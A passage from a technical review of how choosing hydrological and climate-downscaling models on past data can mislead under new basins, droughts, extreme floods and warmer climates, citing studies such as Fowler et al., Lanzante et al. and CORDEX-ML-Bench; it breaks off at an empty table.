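The model simulates three times the observed flow on nine days out of ten and underestimates every flood by 30%, yet its total flow matches the observed total and its NSE is 0.89. The squared errors on the dry days add up to 0.9, while the squared deviations of the observed flow from its mean add up to 78.3, so tripling the low flow lowers the NSE by only about 0.01.

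Arid low flow was the only category in which the LSTM did worse than HBV, with squared errors 31% larger. Both models used the same weather data, so those data must contain the information needed for a better simulation. EvoBench sorts its failures by this reasoning. The networks have a real weakness if they fail where HBV or the National Water Model performs adequately, but the data may be at fault if every model fails.

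The National Water Model, yet another candidate, did best on floods. On the core basins, it underestimated peak days by 13%, while the data-driven models underestimated them by 27% to 44%. Its developers may have calibrated it on some of the test years, which would make its error look smaller, but the gap is large.

The 219% figure is not stable. In the core basins, where Sun and colleagues trained the LSTM from three random starts, its average low-flow error in arid basins was about 63%, and one configuration ranged from 8% to 130% between starts. Giving low-flow days three times the weight in training did not improve results in the arid basins. Showing the network arid and snowy basins three times as often raised its arid NSE from 0.381 to 0.473 without lowering the overall score. Such a change improves a candidate model but does not help choose between candidates. It also requires someone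 to first examine the errors separately, which takes the flow record that an ungauged basin lacks.

### Descriptions that work as name tags

Scores on gauged basins can mislead about ungauged ones because of how a network uses basin attributes. A network trained on many rivers needs some description of each basin to tell them apart. If it is tested on the same basins it trained on, the description can work as an identifier that the network associates with that river's behavior, whatever the numbers in it mean. Such an identifier is useless on a new river because the network has not learned to associate it with any behavior.

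In *Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models*, Qu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one LSTM design with different descriptions of 671 US basins. One description consisted of 17 conventional attributes. Another was an AlphaEarth embedding, 64 numbers that a Google DeepMind model uses to summarize satellite observations of the land surface. As a check, they also tried 64 random numbers per basin.

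| Description of the basin | Median NSE, known basins | Median NSE, unseen basins |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attributes | 0.706 | 0.553 |
| AlphaEarth embedding | 0.708 | 0.612 |
| Random numbers | comparable | 0.137 |

On known basins, a network given random numbers scored about as well as one given real information about each basin. A selector that compared only those scores could easily have picked the random numbers and lost 0.475 on unseen basins. In practice, the uninformative input would be less obvious, such as an attribute that happens to be unique to each basin but has nothing to do with its flow, and the same comparison could miss it too. This experiment measures selection, but among inputs to one kind of network rather than among different models.

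The embedding's advantage has limits too. Qu and colleagues sorted the basins into ten clusters and held out one cluster at a time. The embedding still scored higher, 0.477 to 0.374, when they formed the clusters from conventional attributes. But when they formed them from the embeddings, so that each held-out group looked unlike the rest from space, the two descriptions scored almost the same, 0.349 and 0.355. A selector that had chosen the embedding for its 0.708 would have had a transfer loss of 0.353 there but a regret of only 0.006, because the alternative was hardly better.

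The same study also tested which basins to train on. For each of 100 target basins, Qu and colleagues trained on the 100 most similar other basins, then on 200, and so on up to all 670. With embeddings as both the input and the measure of similarity, only 16% of targets did best with all 670, and about 60% did best with 400 or fewer. These results may suggest, but do not establish, that each basin has its own ideal set of training basins that a selector could find.

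However, chance alone would produce nearly the same figures. There were seven sizes, so if size made no difference, each would be best about 14% of the time, and one of the four smallest would be best 57% of the time. Qu and colleagues warn that the best size may change with the random start, and that they could identify it only by using the target's measured flow. The result supports their more cautious point that adding donors does not reliably help, but it provides little evidence about whether a better selector could gain anything.

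### From a new basin to a new region

How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on how far the target is from the training data, and hydrologists use two standard tests to measure this loss. In an ungauged-basin test, they hold out basins at random, so most held-out basins have gauged neighbours in the training set. In an ungauged-region test, they hold out a whole contiguous region, so the model has to extrapolate.

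In *Ensembling differentiable process-based and data-driven models with diverse meteorological forcing datasets*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) ran both tests, along with an ordinary gauged test on later years, for 531 US basins. They compared an LSTM with a hybrid called δHBV, in which a neural network uses the weather and the basin's attributes to set the parameters of HBV, and HBV's equations then calculate the flow. The hybrid must conserve water, whereas the LSTM can produce any flow that fits the data. They trained both models on each of three weather datasets and also averaged the results over all three.

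| Weather data | Gauged: LSTM / hybrid | Ungauged basins: LSTM / hybrid | Ungauged regions: LSTM / hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.736 / 0.740 | 0.703 / 0.707 | 0.578 / 0.622 |
| NLDAS | 0.736 / 0.719 | 0.695 / 0.671 | 0.546 / 0.592 |
| Maurer | 0.717 / 0.728 | 0.694 / 0.683 | 0.562 / 0.592 |
| Average of all three | 0.808 / 0.795 | 0.768 / 0.758 | 0.656 / 0.685 |

With all three datasets, a selector that relies on the gauged test picks the LSTM. This is still the right choice in ungauged basins, so the regret there is zero. The hybrid is better in ungauged regions, where picking the LSTM gives a regret of about 0.03 and a transfer loss of about 0.12. The transfer loss is less certain than the regret because the gauged test covers 1995–2010, while the other two tests cover only 1995–1999.

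In the rows for single datasets, the model that scores best on gauged rivers changes with the weather data, by margins of 0.004 to 0.017. In ungauged regions, the hybrid scores best with every dataset, by 0.030 to 0.046. A selector relying on the gauged scores would therefore have chosen correctly for new regions with Daymet or Maurer and wrongly with NLDAS, with no way to tell from those scores which case applied.

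This fits earlier studies, which Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions* as showing that hybrids rival LSTMs in ungauged basins and outperform them in ungauged regions.

Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the LSTM can learn to correct errors in the weather data. If a dataset consistently records storms a day late in some valley, the LSTM can shift the flow to compensate, while the hybrid's water balance leaves it less room to do so. They found that the basins where the LSTM beat the hybrid tended to be those where the hybrid improved when they averaged several weather datasets, as one would expect if poor weather data had been holding it back. A correction learned in one valley may not hold in another. If this explanation is right, part of the LSTM's score on gauged rivers reflects a skill that may not help in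 a new region, but a selector that relies on that score counts it in full.

Some tests in new regions provide no evidence about model selection because they use only one kind of model. Dubey, Ghosh and Bhatia (2025), in *Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages*, trained a separate LSTM-based network for each of 18 US regions and tested each one in the others. Median NSE fell from 0.88 within regions to 0.44 across them, and the share of negative NSE scores rose from 4% to 25%. The networks' skill at detecting flood peaks fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73 on a score that penalises both missed peaks and false alarms.

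This is a large loss, but it measures only transfer. The medians don't show how much regret, if any, a selector would have when choosing which region's network to borrow for a new region. The networks also imitated the output of GloFAS, a global flood-forecasting system, and Dubey and colleagues scored them against its simulated flow instead of gauge measurements. Real rivers could well be harder to predict, because one physical model produced all of the simulated flow and that flow contains no gauge errors.

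### Averaging instead of choosing

Li and colleagues also averaged the LSTM and the hybrid. The average beat both models in all 12 combinations of weather data and test in the table. With all three weather datasets, it scored 0.819 on gauged basins, 0.786 on ungauged basins and 0.701 in ungauged regions. If the average is on the list of candidates, a selector that chooses by gauged scores will pick it, and its regret will be zero in both ungauged tests.

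Averaging the hybrid with LSTMs works because the two kinds of model make different mistakes, which partly offset each other. The benefit grew with the difficulty of the test. When both used all the weather data, adding the hybrid to an average of LSTMs raised the median by 0.01 on gauged basins and by 0.04 in ungauged regions. Combining different kinds of model seems to matter more here than giving one model extra data. A single LSTM that used all three weather datasets had held the previous record on gauged basins, but it did much worse in both ungauged tests.

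A plain average is still a compromise. Li and colleagues tried several weighting schemes and settled on equal weights as the best practical option. When they instead fitted the weights to the measured flow of the test period, the results improved significantly, and the best weights were often very uneven within a single basin. A good selector could therefore still do better than the average in individual basins, but finding those weights required measurements that ungauged basins do not have.

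Averaging also does little where every member fails. In many basins of the Great Plains, even the combined model reached an NSE of only 0.3 to 0.4. Weather stations are sparse there, and Li and colleagues say that neither model handles dams, water use or dry conditions well in the central and western US. Most of the error in such basins probably doesn't come from the selector, and reducing it would take better weather data or models that account for dams and water use.

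## When the climate of the same river changes

On a river with a gauge, unlike in an ungauged basin, software can score every candidate model on the river's own flow. But that record comes from past weather, and people use the chosen model to plan for future weather. If the climate dries, or a storm exceeds anything on record, the model has to predict the same river in a new regime.

### Klemeš's ladder of tests

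For forty years, hydrologists have had a way to check for this. *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (Klemeš, 1986) proposed a series of tests that get harder as the modelling task does. *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* (Refsgaard and Knudsen, 1996) groups these tests by whether the target river has a gauge and whether its climate is stable.

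| | Similar climate | Different climate |
|---|---|---|
| Gauged basin | Split-sample test: fit on part of the record, score on the rest | Differential split-sample test: fit on wet years, score on dry ones, or the reverse |
| Ungauged basin | Proxy-basin test: fit on one gauged basin, score on another | Both changes at once |

Testing on EvoBench's held-out clusters is a demanding form of the proxy-basin test. Klemeš considered passing such tests necessary but not sufficient, because they only measure how well simulated flow matches measured flow.

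### Choosing on wet years, scoring on dry ones

Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2016), in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*, ran differential tests on Australian rivers. One was Home Creek, which drains 182 square kilometres. A selector could use their procedure as follows:

1. Find the seven consecutive years with the lowest flow and set them aside.
2. Fit each candidate to all the other years, which are wetter on average, and choose the one with the highest KGE.
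3. Run the chosen model on the dry years with the same parameters and score it against the measured flow.

The five models tested include Sacramento, which has 13 adjustable parameters and is common in the United States, and IHACRES, which has eight and is common in Australia.

| | KGE, wetter years | KGE, driest seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| IHACRES | 0.88 | 0.92 |

If these were the only candidates, the selector would pick Sacramento by a margin of 0.02, and Sacramento's score would fall by 0.39 in the dry years. The transfer loss is 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02 and the selection regret is 0.92 − 0.51 = 0.41. IHACRES did slightly better in the drought than in the other years, but someone who tested only Sacramento would probably conclude that drought makes this river hard to model.

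### Every pair of decades

The result of a single split-sample test depends heavily on which years end up on each side of the split. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, avoided this by sliding a ten-year window, one year at a time, along the records of 216 catchments in southeast Australia. They fitted three models in each window and tested them on every window that did not overlap with it, which gave an average of 125 tests per catchment for each model.

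Their measure of loss compares two parameter sets for the same model in the same target decade. It divides the error of the set carried over from another decade by the error of the set fitted to the target decade, then subtracts 1. A value of 0.2 means the carried-over set has 20% more error than the model's best for that decade. If each parameter set counts as a separate candidate, this is selection regret expressed as a ratio, and it leaves out transfer loss.

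When rainfall was similar in both decades, the median loss was 18% to 20%. When the calibration decade was 15% wetter than the target, the loss rose to about 30% for the models GR4J and SIMHYD, and 40% for the third model, MORDOR6. Much of the loss therefore occurs even without a change in average rainfall. Some of it is unavoidable, because parameters fitted to the target decade also fit that decade's measurement errors. Moving from a dry decade to a wet one did less harm than moving from a wet decade to a dry one.

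The models also overestimated the total volume of flow when calibrated in a wetter decade and underestimated it when calibrated in a drier one. The error averaged about 20% where rainfall differed by 10% to 20% and potential evaporation, the amount that would evaporate if water were unlimited, differed by 1% to 2%.

Changes in temperature had no comparable effect on the overall error. This is weak evidence that a much warmer climate would not increase the error, because lack of water limits evaporation in these catchments and the decades differed far more in rainfall than in potential evaporation.

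Rivers also differed widely around these averages. The loss was about the same whatever the change in rainfall on the Rose River, but it depended strongly on rainfall on Pranjip Creek, where calibrating on a wetter decade nearly always gave higher simulated flows. Coron and colleagues could not relate the severity of the problem to catchment or climate characteristics, although the worst cases were on rivers that turn relatively little of their rain into flow. An automated selector would therefore have trouble distinguishing these kinds of river in advance.

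### The long drought

During the Millennium Drought of 1997 to 2009, rivers in some parts of southeast Australia carried even less water than the low rainfall would suggest. Fowler and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Saft and colleagues found that the relation between annual rainfall and runoff had changed in some catchments, more often in dry, flat ones with little forest. In those catchments, the drought looks like a concept shift as well as a covariate shift.

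A model calibrated on a record with isolated dry years may still be inaccurate in a long drought. Suppose 600 mm of rain gives 80 mm of flow in a single dry year, when the ground still holds water from the year before, but only 40 mm in the sixth dry year in a row. A model whose soil store refills every winter will simulate about 80 mm in both years.

GR4JMOD, a modified version of GR4J, has a longer memory than GR4J because its simulated soil can dry out below the level at which it produces runoff, so past dry years continue to reduce the flow. Whether the drought counts as a concept shift therefore depends partly on the model. If a model's stores carry forward the effect of earlier dry years, drier initial soil explains some of the apparent change in the relation between rain and flow.

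Rainfall in the southwest declined in the 1970s, and local water authorities responded by running their long-term planning simulations only on data from after 1975. This keeps the calibration climate closer to the present one, but it shortens the record and does not help if the region dries further.

### Good parameter sets that calibration passed over

Fowler and colleagues applied the differential test to five models in each of 86 catchments with little human disturbance, giving 430 combinations of model and catchment. They used KGE because NSE can hide bias on rivers as variable as these.

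In the wetter years, every model had a median KGE of at least 0.8, and GR4J and GR4JMOD appeared to do best. In the dry years, those two models scored below zero in more than a quarter of the catchments, while IHACRES did comparatively well, with a median of 0.67. A selector that used the wetter years would probably have favoured two of the models most likely to fail badly in the drought.

Most hydrologists had taken such results as evidence that the models cannot simulate rivers in a changing climate. Fowler and colleagues suspected that calibration was choosing the wrong parameters. For each combination, they used an optimiser to find the Pareto front, the parameter sets that no other set can beat in one period without scoring lower in the other. If the front includes a set that scores well in both periods, the model's equations can simulate both.

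IHACRES on the Rocky River, where flow in the dry years was only 40% of the long-term average, shows the difference.

| Parameter set | KGE, wetter years | KGE, dry years |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the wetter years | 0.835 | 0.581 |
| Best in the dry years | 0.621 | 0.833 |
| Several sets on the front | above 0.8 | above 0.8 |

Calibration on the wetter years picks the parameter set in the top row. Choosing a different set would have lowered the score by less than 0.035 in those years and raised it by at least 0.219 in the dry ones. Almost all of the drop from 0.835 to 0.581 is therefore selection regret. This regret arises within a single model, since the rejected sets use the same equations with different parameter values.

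Fowler and colleagues then counted how often this happened, using two pass marks that a parameter set had to exceed in both periods.

| Pass mark (KGE) | Combinations that failed the differential test | Failures where a passing set existed | Failures where none existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 282 of 430 | 155 | 127 |
| 0.8 | 347 of 430 | 120 | 227 |

At the lower pass mark, more than half of the apparent model failures occurred because calibration didn't pick the right parameters. IHACRES could pass in 74 of the 86 catchments, but ordinary calibration found a passing parameter set in only 37. At the higher mark, poor parameter choice explained about a third of the failures, so its share depends a lot on how good a simulation has to be.

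The counts do not show how much accuracy was lost in each case. A combination that scored 0.69 in the dry years and could have scored 0.71 counts the same as one that scored below zero. The catchments where no model passed tended to be drier and flatter and to have larger drops in flow. Fowler and colleagues take this pattern as a reason to improve how models generate flow in such places, rather than blame data errors for every remaining failure.

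Having several models to choose from helped somewhat. At the lower pass mark, at least one of the five models passed the ordinary test in 46 catchments. Another 28 had a parameter set that passed but that calibration missed, and 12 had none. The figure of 46 is optimistic for a real selector, which would have to pick a model that would pass from among the five.

The differential test can also hide the benefit of a better model. On the Rocky River, GR4J and GR4JMOD scored about the same when each was fitted to one period and tested on the other. But their Pareto fronts showed that GR4JMOD offered better compromises between the two periods. A developer who relied on the differential test would have discarded this improvement.

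### Could anyone have found them in time?

Fowler and colleagues found the robust parameter sets using flow measurements from the drought itself. They acknowledge that their method has no independent evaluation period and cannot work until the new climate has occurred. They offer it as a check on existing tests, not as a way to calibrate models.

On the Rocky River, a planner with only the wetter years would see one parameter set with a KGE of 0.835 and others slightly below it. The planner could not use the KGE for those years to distinguish a set that will still perform well in the drought from one with the same score that will not. The optimiser also tried at least 10,000 parameter sets per combination, so a few may have passed partly by luck. For these models and this pass mark, a better choice of parameters could therefore have rescued at most 155 combinations, and a method without access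 to the drought data would probably rescue fewer.

The objection is weaker against the claim about the models themselves. A single parameter set that works in both periods shows that the equations can reproduce the flow in both, even if nobody could have identified that set beforehand. But it does not show that the equations are right. On the Harvey River in Western Australia, a set that did well in both periods still produced a ten-year average flow that drifted away from the measurements.

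Some of the regret may be avoidable without knowing the future. Fowler and colleagues describe work by Hartmann and Bárdossy (2005) on a German catchment, where models fitted to wet years systematically overestimated flow in dry ones unless the calibration score included errors over longer periods, such as whole years. Combining daily and annual scores cut the error in annual flow from 30% to 10%. This result comes from one catchment, though. Trotter and colleagues (2021) also concluded in *"Naïve" inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient* that a wider range of weather in the calibration data is not enough by itself.

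The drought is a reasonable stand-in for moderate climate change in this region. It reduced flow by a median of 55% in the catchments Fowler and colleagues studied, and most projections for 0.9°C of warming showed smaller declines. Greater warming could push rivers into conditions outside the record, for which even the hindsight test would have no data.

### Borrowing parameters from drier places

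If a river's own record contains no long drought, data from other rivers may help. Instead of searching freely for the best fit, the software can choose from a parameter library, a collection of ready-made parameter sets. According to the documentation of airGR, a package of river models from the French group HYCAR-Hydro, this works better than ordinary calibration when six months of data or less are available.

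Hughes and Kim (2025), in *Development and evaluation of "climate-robust" rainfall runoff model parameter libraries*, tested the idea for climate change with the GR4J and Sacramento models on 207 Australian catchments. They kept only the parameter sets that gave roughly the right runoff coefficient across all the catchments, then chose from these the sets that best fitted each river. They compared the results with an ordinary search for the best local fit.

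The library involved trade-offs in NSE and average bias on the historical record, but its simulations behaved more realistically when Hughes and Kim altered the climate. The locally fitted parameters still gave tolerable runoff coefficients at many sites when rainfall fell by up to 25%, but larger reductions brought a high risk of overestimating or underestimating them. In an earlier, stricter guideline, Vaze and colleagues (2010), whose work Fowler and colleagues review, found that calibrated models were generally acceptable only if rainfall was no more than 15% below its calibration level.

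A selector that ranks both methods by historical fit will tend to choose local calibration, because an unrestricted search can nearly always match the past at least as well as a restricted one. The library's advantage appears only in a climate for which there are no flow measurements, so it is hard to verify. "Realistic" here depends on the assumption that a catchment in a drier future will behave like a catchment that is dry today. Vegetation and groundwater may take decades to adjust, and the Millennium Drought showed that the relation between rain and flow can shift in the meantime. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, nevertheless makes both libraries available for climate change studies in *Libraries for hydrologic model (GR4J and Sacramento) parameters* (2025).

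Degenne and colleagues shared information between rivers by training one neural network to set the parameters of their annual model for all their catchments at once, rather than choosing from a library. They compared it with a separate linear regression for each catchment. The two approaches scored almost the same when both used the full record, but the shared network did better on years left out of the fitting.

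The shared network's parameters also remained physically plausible without imposed limits. For example, an extra millimetre of rain never added more than a millimetre of flow in the typical range of catchments. The local regressions often set the effect of evaporation to zero because the records were too short to establish it. Scores on the fitted years would have given a selector almost no reason to prefer the shared network, although it was the better choice for other years with a similar climate.

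### Floods that level off

Extreme rain causes a different problem for the LSTM, which led EvoBench's gauged ranking. Its simulated flow has a built-in ceiling. Before conversion to millimetres, the flow from an LSTM with 64 memory units is a weighted sum:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆₄h₆₄

Training fixes the constant b and the weights w. Each h is a gate value between 0 and 1 multiplied by a tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. So the predicted flow can never exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₆₄|, however much rain falls.

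In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) calculated this ceiling for LSTMs trained on 196 Swiss catchments. It averaged 73 mm of flow per day, although the training data included a flood of 183 mm and 66 days above 73 mm. In practice, the networks never produced more than 60 mm, even when fed an unrealistic 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days.

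The ceiling explains only part of this behaviour, because many memory units were still far from their limits in the one-day storms. Baste and colleagues found that the gates were also responsible. An LSTM's input gate controls how much new information enters its memory, and its forget gate controls how much old information remains. In most of the one-day storms, the input gate kept out the extra rain, or the forget gate discarded most of the earlier information.

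To see how this affects a plausible flood, Baste and colleagues replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with storms that Swiss statistics predict once in 50, 100 or 300 years. They compared the LSTM with a hybrid of the δHBV type. For the three one-day events with the most runoff, the responses from the 50-year to the 300-year storm were:

| | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Rain | 39% |
| Flow simulated by the LSTM | 6% |
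| Flow simulated by the hybrid | 51% |

Hydrologists generally expect a larger share of the rain to run off as a storm grows, because more of the ground becomes saturated. In the LSTM, the ratio of peak flow to rain fell by about a quarter. The gap between the two models was smaller when the rain was spread over three or five days.

These storms are invented, so there are no flow measurements from which to calculate selection regret. The hybrid's response may also be wrong, because it was close to proportional to the rain, whereas a real river might rise more steeply. The stronger evidence against the LSTM is that it could not reproduce the largest floods in its own training data.

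Ordinary scores barely show this. Days above the ceiling made up about 0.01% of the training data. In the test years, the LSTM reached a median NSE of 0.84, against 0.79 for the hybrid. Before Baste and colleagues changed the rainfall, the LSTM also had the smaller error on the 201 very wet days, so a selector using either measure would pick it.

Larger networks and more varied training data raise the limit on simulated flow but do not remove it. With 256 memory units and US catchments added to the training data, the highest simulated flow rose to 110 mm, still well below the largest floods in either country's records. Hybrids may be a safer choice for extremes. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* that their hybrid performed much like an LSTM in most cases but had slightly lower errors and higher peaks in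 the most extreme ones. Bohl and colleagues found that hybrids generalise better to warmer conditions than purely data-driven or process-based models.

The simulated flood looks normal. The flow rises with the storm, peaks and then recedes, and a peak of 60 mm per day is already a very large flood. The levelling off is visible only when someone runs storms of increasing size and compares the peaks. An engineer who runs only the 300-year storm to size a flood barrier sees one believable peak and cannot tell that a much smaller storm would have produced nearly the same one.

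## Downscaling methods chosen on today's climate

To plan for a river in a warmer climate, hydrologists also need future weather to run through the chosen model, which they get from global climate models. These typically resolve details of about 100 to 200 km, while impact studies may need 1 to 10 km, according to *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate* (Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues, 2018). Downscaling supplies the missing detail. There are many downscaling methods, and all the measurements for comparing them come from the past.

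### How statistical downscaling works

One way to add detail is to run a regional climate model, which simulates the physics of a smaller area on a finer grid. This takes a great deal of computing. Statistical downscaling is much cheaper and usually goes like this:

1. Collect large-scale predictors for a past period, such as temperature, humidity and wind averaged over wide areas.
2. Collect local measurements for the same period, such as the daily maximum temperature in a particular valley.
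3. Fit a relation that turns the predictors into local values. It can be anything from a linear regression to a large neural network.
4. Put a global model's output for a future period through the fitted relation to get local values for that period.

The last step assumes that a relation fitted to the past will still hold in the future, which climate scientists call stationarity. This allows the climate to change, as long as the same large-scale conditions still produce the same local weather. The assumption fails in a valley that loses its spring snow, because bare ground warms more in the sun than snow does. As with the Australian drought, the choice of inputs matters, and a method that also used snow cover as a predictor might remain accurate.

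Researchers usually test a downscaling method by fitting it to some past years and predicting others. Lanzante and colleagues consider this useful but no substitute for a test on the future, because past years differ far less from one another than they do from the late 21st century. Hydrologists can test a model on a drought left out of the fitting, as in the differential split-sample test, but no measured record contains a climate several degrees warmer than today's.

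### A simulated future to score against

A perfect-model experiment gets around the missing measurements by using a detailed climate model's output, for both a past and a future period, in place of observations. Researchers average the output over large blocks to imitate a coarse global model, fit the downscaling method to the past period alone, and apply it to the coarse future output. They then compare the result with the detailed future output. The model is called "perfect" only because its output is treated as the truth, and it may still contain errors.

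Lanzante and colleagues, at a NOAA laboratory in Princeton, used a model with a 25 km grid and averaged its output to about 200 km. They used 1979–2008 as the past and 2086–2095, simulated with high emissions and strong warming, as the future. In an earlier test by the same group, one downscaling method cut the error in the coarse temperatures by about 50% in the past and by 30% to 40% in the future. The method was still well worth using, but its past score overstated its future benefit. The errors grew most along coasts. Because the test covered only one method, it is evidence about how well a method's performance carries over to a warmer climate, but not about how well past scores work for choosing between methods.

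### Opposite winners in Florida and Colorado

The 2018 paper compares two versions of quantile mapping, which sorts the modelled and observed temperatures separately and matches them by rank. If the hottest tenth of July days begins at 31°C in the coarse model and at 34°C in the observations, a modelled 31°C becomes 34°C. The raw version maps the temperatures themselves. The anomaly version subtracts the coarse model's average for the time of year, maps the remainder, and adds the average back. The two versions have nearly the same error for past temperatures when averaged over the contiguous United States.

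Lanzante and colleagues give a skill score for both versions at two places. It is based on the root-mean-square error, and higher is better.

| | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|
| Florida in July, raw version | 42.8 | 5.1 |
| Florida in July, anomaly version | 39.9 | 42.1 |
| Colorado in May, raw version | 29.0 | 71.2 |
| Colorado in May, anomaly version | 21.8 | 24.7 |

A selector relying on past scores would pick the raw version at both places. That choice is correct in Colorado, where the score rises. In Florida the score falls by 37.7. Only 0.7 of that is transfer loss, and the other 37.0 is selection regret, because the rejected version works as well in the future as the chosen one did in the past.

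The Florida site is on land, but the coarse grid cell around it also covers some ocean, which keeps the modelled hot days too cool. Suppose that past July highs run from 28 to 32°C in the coarse model and from 28 to 36°C on the ground. The right correction then grows from zero on the coolest days to 4°C on the hottest. If both warm by 5°C, the coarse model gives 33 to 37°C, all above the old maximum of 32°C, so the raw version has no past ranks to match. It follows a common rule and adds the correction for the old maximum, 4°C, to every day. A day that should stay at 33°C becomes 37°C. The anomaly version uses only each day's difference from the average, so it gets all of these days right.

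In Colorado, the same subtraction causes the error. The site is a valley high in the mountains. On past May days with snow on the ground, it was often about 10°C colder than the coarse cell, which also covers lower, snow-free land. The fitted relation therefore applies a large cold correction at lower temperatures and almost none at the highest. In the 2090s, the simulated snow is gone by May, and the raw temperatures are high enough to fall mostly in the snow-free part of the relation, as they should. Subtracting the average shifts them back into the range of the snowy days, so the anomaly version applies the cold correction even though the snow has gone.

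Neither version is a safe default. The anomaly version does better in the future on average across the country, but a selector that used it everywhere would have a regret of 46.5 at the Colorado site in May. Lanzante and colleagues conclude that it would be difficult or impossible to discover the problem from historical data alone. In Florida, software could at least have counted the future days hotter than any in the training data. But in Colorado, a user of the anomaly version would probably find that count reassuring, because the subtraction brings the future days back into the range of the training data.

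Lanzante and colleagues chose the two sites as examples of two kinds of failure, so the scores there do not show how common such failures are. Averaged over the country, both versions improved considerably on the coarse temperatures, even in the future. The researchers compared the versions without running any selector. They also did not test the methods behind most of the downscaled data on public US servers, although many of those methods include a step of the same general kind.

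### Forty methods in three regions

*CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026), the largest perfect-model comparison so far, covers far more candidates, with 40 configurations of 21 machine-learning designs from 13 institutions. The designs range from a small neural network and boosted decision trees to vision transformers, a graph network, a fine-tuned foundation model and several kinds of generative model. A generative model produces several plausible detailed maps for each day, while a deterministic model produces only one.

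The regions are the European Alps, New Zealand and Southern Africa. Each method received five variables at three heights in the atmosphere on a grid of about 200 km, and had to produce daily rainfall and maximum temperature at about 10 km. A regional climate model supplied the truth. The teams trained each method in two ways:

- on 1961–1980 only, as someone working from real measurements would have to do;
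- on 1961–1980 plus 2080–2099 under high emissions, which is possible only when imitating a climate model.

Rampal and colleagues then scored both on 1981–2000 and on 2041–2060. The teams had the predictors for these periods but not the answers, so they could not tune their methods to the answers.

The table compares the changes between the two test periods in the regional model with those from methods trained only on the past.

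| | Alps | Southern Africa | New Zealand | Most methods trained on the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the year | +2.27°C | +2.74°C | +2.26°C | +1.5 to +2.0°C |
| Wettest day of the year | +7.5% | +18.2% | +18.5% | +2% to +8% |

Nearly all 40 configurations underestimated the warming, whatever their design. A few got even the direction of rainfall change wrong, such as one network that gave a decrease of about 2.5% in both Southern Africa and New Zealand. Others overestimated the rainfall increase, including a generative model that gave 23% for Southern Africa.

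Most of this is transfer loss. When almost every candidate errs in the same direction, a better selector helps little. Averaging doesn't help much either, because the errors don't offset each other as they partly did in the river models. The shared error is also hard to notice, since a planner who ran ten of these methods and got between 1.5 and 2.0°C from all of them might well take the agreement as confirmation.

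Adding the future years to the training data mostly solved the problem for temperature, with most methods within 0.1 to 0.3°C of the true change. For the wettest day, the average predicted change rose by about 5 percentage points but usually remained too small. The retrained methods also had 40 years of training data instead of 20. Rampal and colleagues think the extra data explains only part of the gain, because most methods scored about the same on 1981–2000 whichever way they were trained.

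Suppose a selector compares two copies of one network on 1981–2000, one trained only on the past and the other on both periods. They perform almost equally well, so the selector could pick either, but the copy trained only on the past will underestimate the warming by several tenths of a degree.

### Whether the ranking survives

For methods trained only on past climate, the rainfall rankings were largely the same in 1981–2000 and 2041–2060, but the temperature rankings were not. On measures such as the hottest day of the year, some methods rose from near the bottom to near the top and others fell from near the top to near the bottom, which Rampal and colleagues call "apparently random rank reversals". These reversals largely disappeared when the training data included future climate, which suggests that extrapolation caused them.

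The ranking is less stable for temperature, even though temperature is easier to downscale. This is probably because most methods do well on it, so small changes are enough to reorder them. For the wettest day of the year, errors within the benchmark differed between methods by nearly a factor of ten, which makes the order harder to change. If near-ties explain the temperature reversals, many of those reversals would matter little to a user. But the individual temperature scores also changed substantially between periods, so near-ties are probably not the whole explanation.

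One generative model, RCMGEM-mv-orog from the University of Bristol, ranked first or second overall for both variables, both ways of training and both test periods. A selector that averaged ranks over all the measures on past data would have placed it at or near the top, and it would have been a good choice. However, the overall ranking leaves out the error in the climate-change signal, and Rampal and colleagues warn that even top-ranked methods can underestimate the change in extreme rainfall.

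A selector that used only daily error, the usual score in machine learning, would have done worse. For rainfall, some methods with a low daily error did poorly on long-term averages and extremes, and some with a high daily error did well. A method can keep its daily error low by predicting smooth, moderate rain everywhere, which is of little use to someone designing a storm drain. As with KGE and the river models, the choice of score can lead to the wrong method being selected even in today's climate.

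CORDEX-ML-Bench compares methods but does not automatically select among them. Several teams did use automatic selection within their own entries, using validation scores to decide when to stop training. The rankings therefore partly reflect how well each team tuned its method.

### Software that chose a network on 1995–2005

Wang, Yadav and Ganguly (2026) do use a selector in *Domain-Adaptive Climate Downscaling Under Temporal Distribution Shift*. They downscaled daily temperature over the United States from a 2° grid to a 0.5° grid, and a search program called Optuna chose the size and training settings of their neural network. Optuna trained candidates on 1951–1994 and kept the one with the smallest error on 1995–2005, so no detailed data from after 2005 influenced the choice. Wang and colleagues then retrained the network with the chosen size and settings on 1951–2005 and scored it on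 three later periods up to 2099.

The paper does not report how the rejected settings performed in the future climate, so the regret of this selection procedure cannot be calculated. The chosen network has the greatest width that the search allowed. The published scores don't show whether that width is just as good a choice for a climate 6°C warmer or whether a smaller network would extrapolate better.

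The same doubt applies to the paper's main idea, domain adaptation. Global models already produce coarse data for the future, and only the local detail is missing. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to tell past days from future days using the main network's internal features. They trained the main network to make the two hard to distinguish while still reproducing the detailed past. A weight sets how much the first of these goals counts. They used Optuna to choose that weight with 1995–2005 standing in for the future, so it was selected on a much smaller climate shift than the one it is meant to handle.

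It still worked well. The table gives the root-mean-square error in °C for one of the three pairs of global and regional models. QDM and CDF-t are statistical corrections related to quantile mapping.

| | 2006–2040 | 2041–2070 | 2071–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
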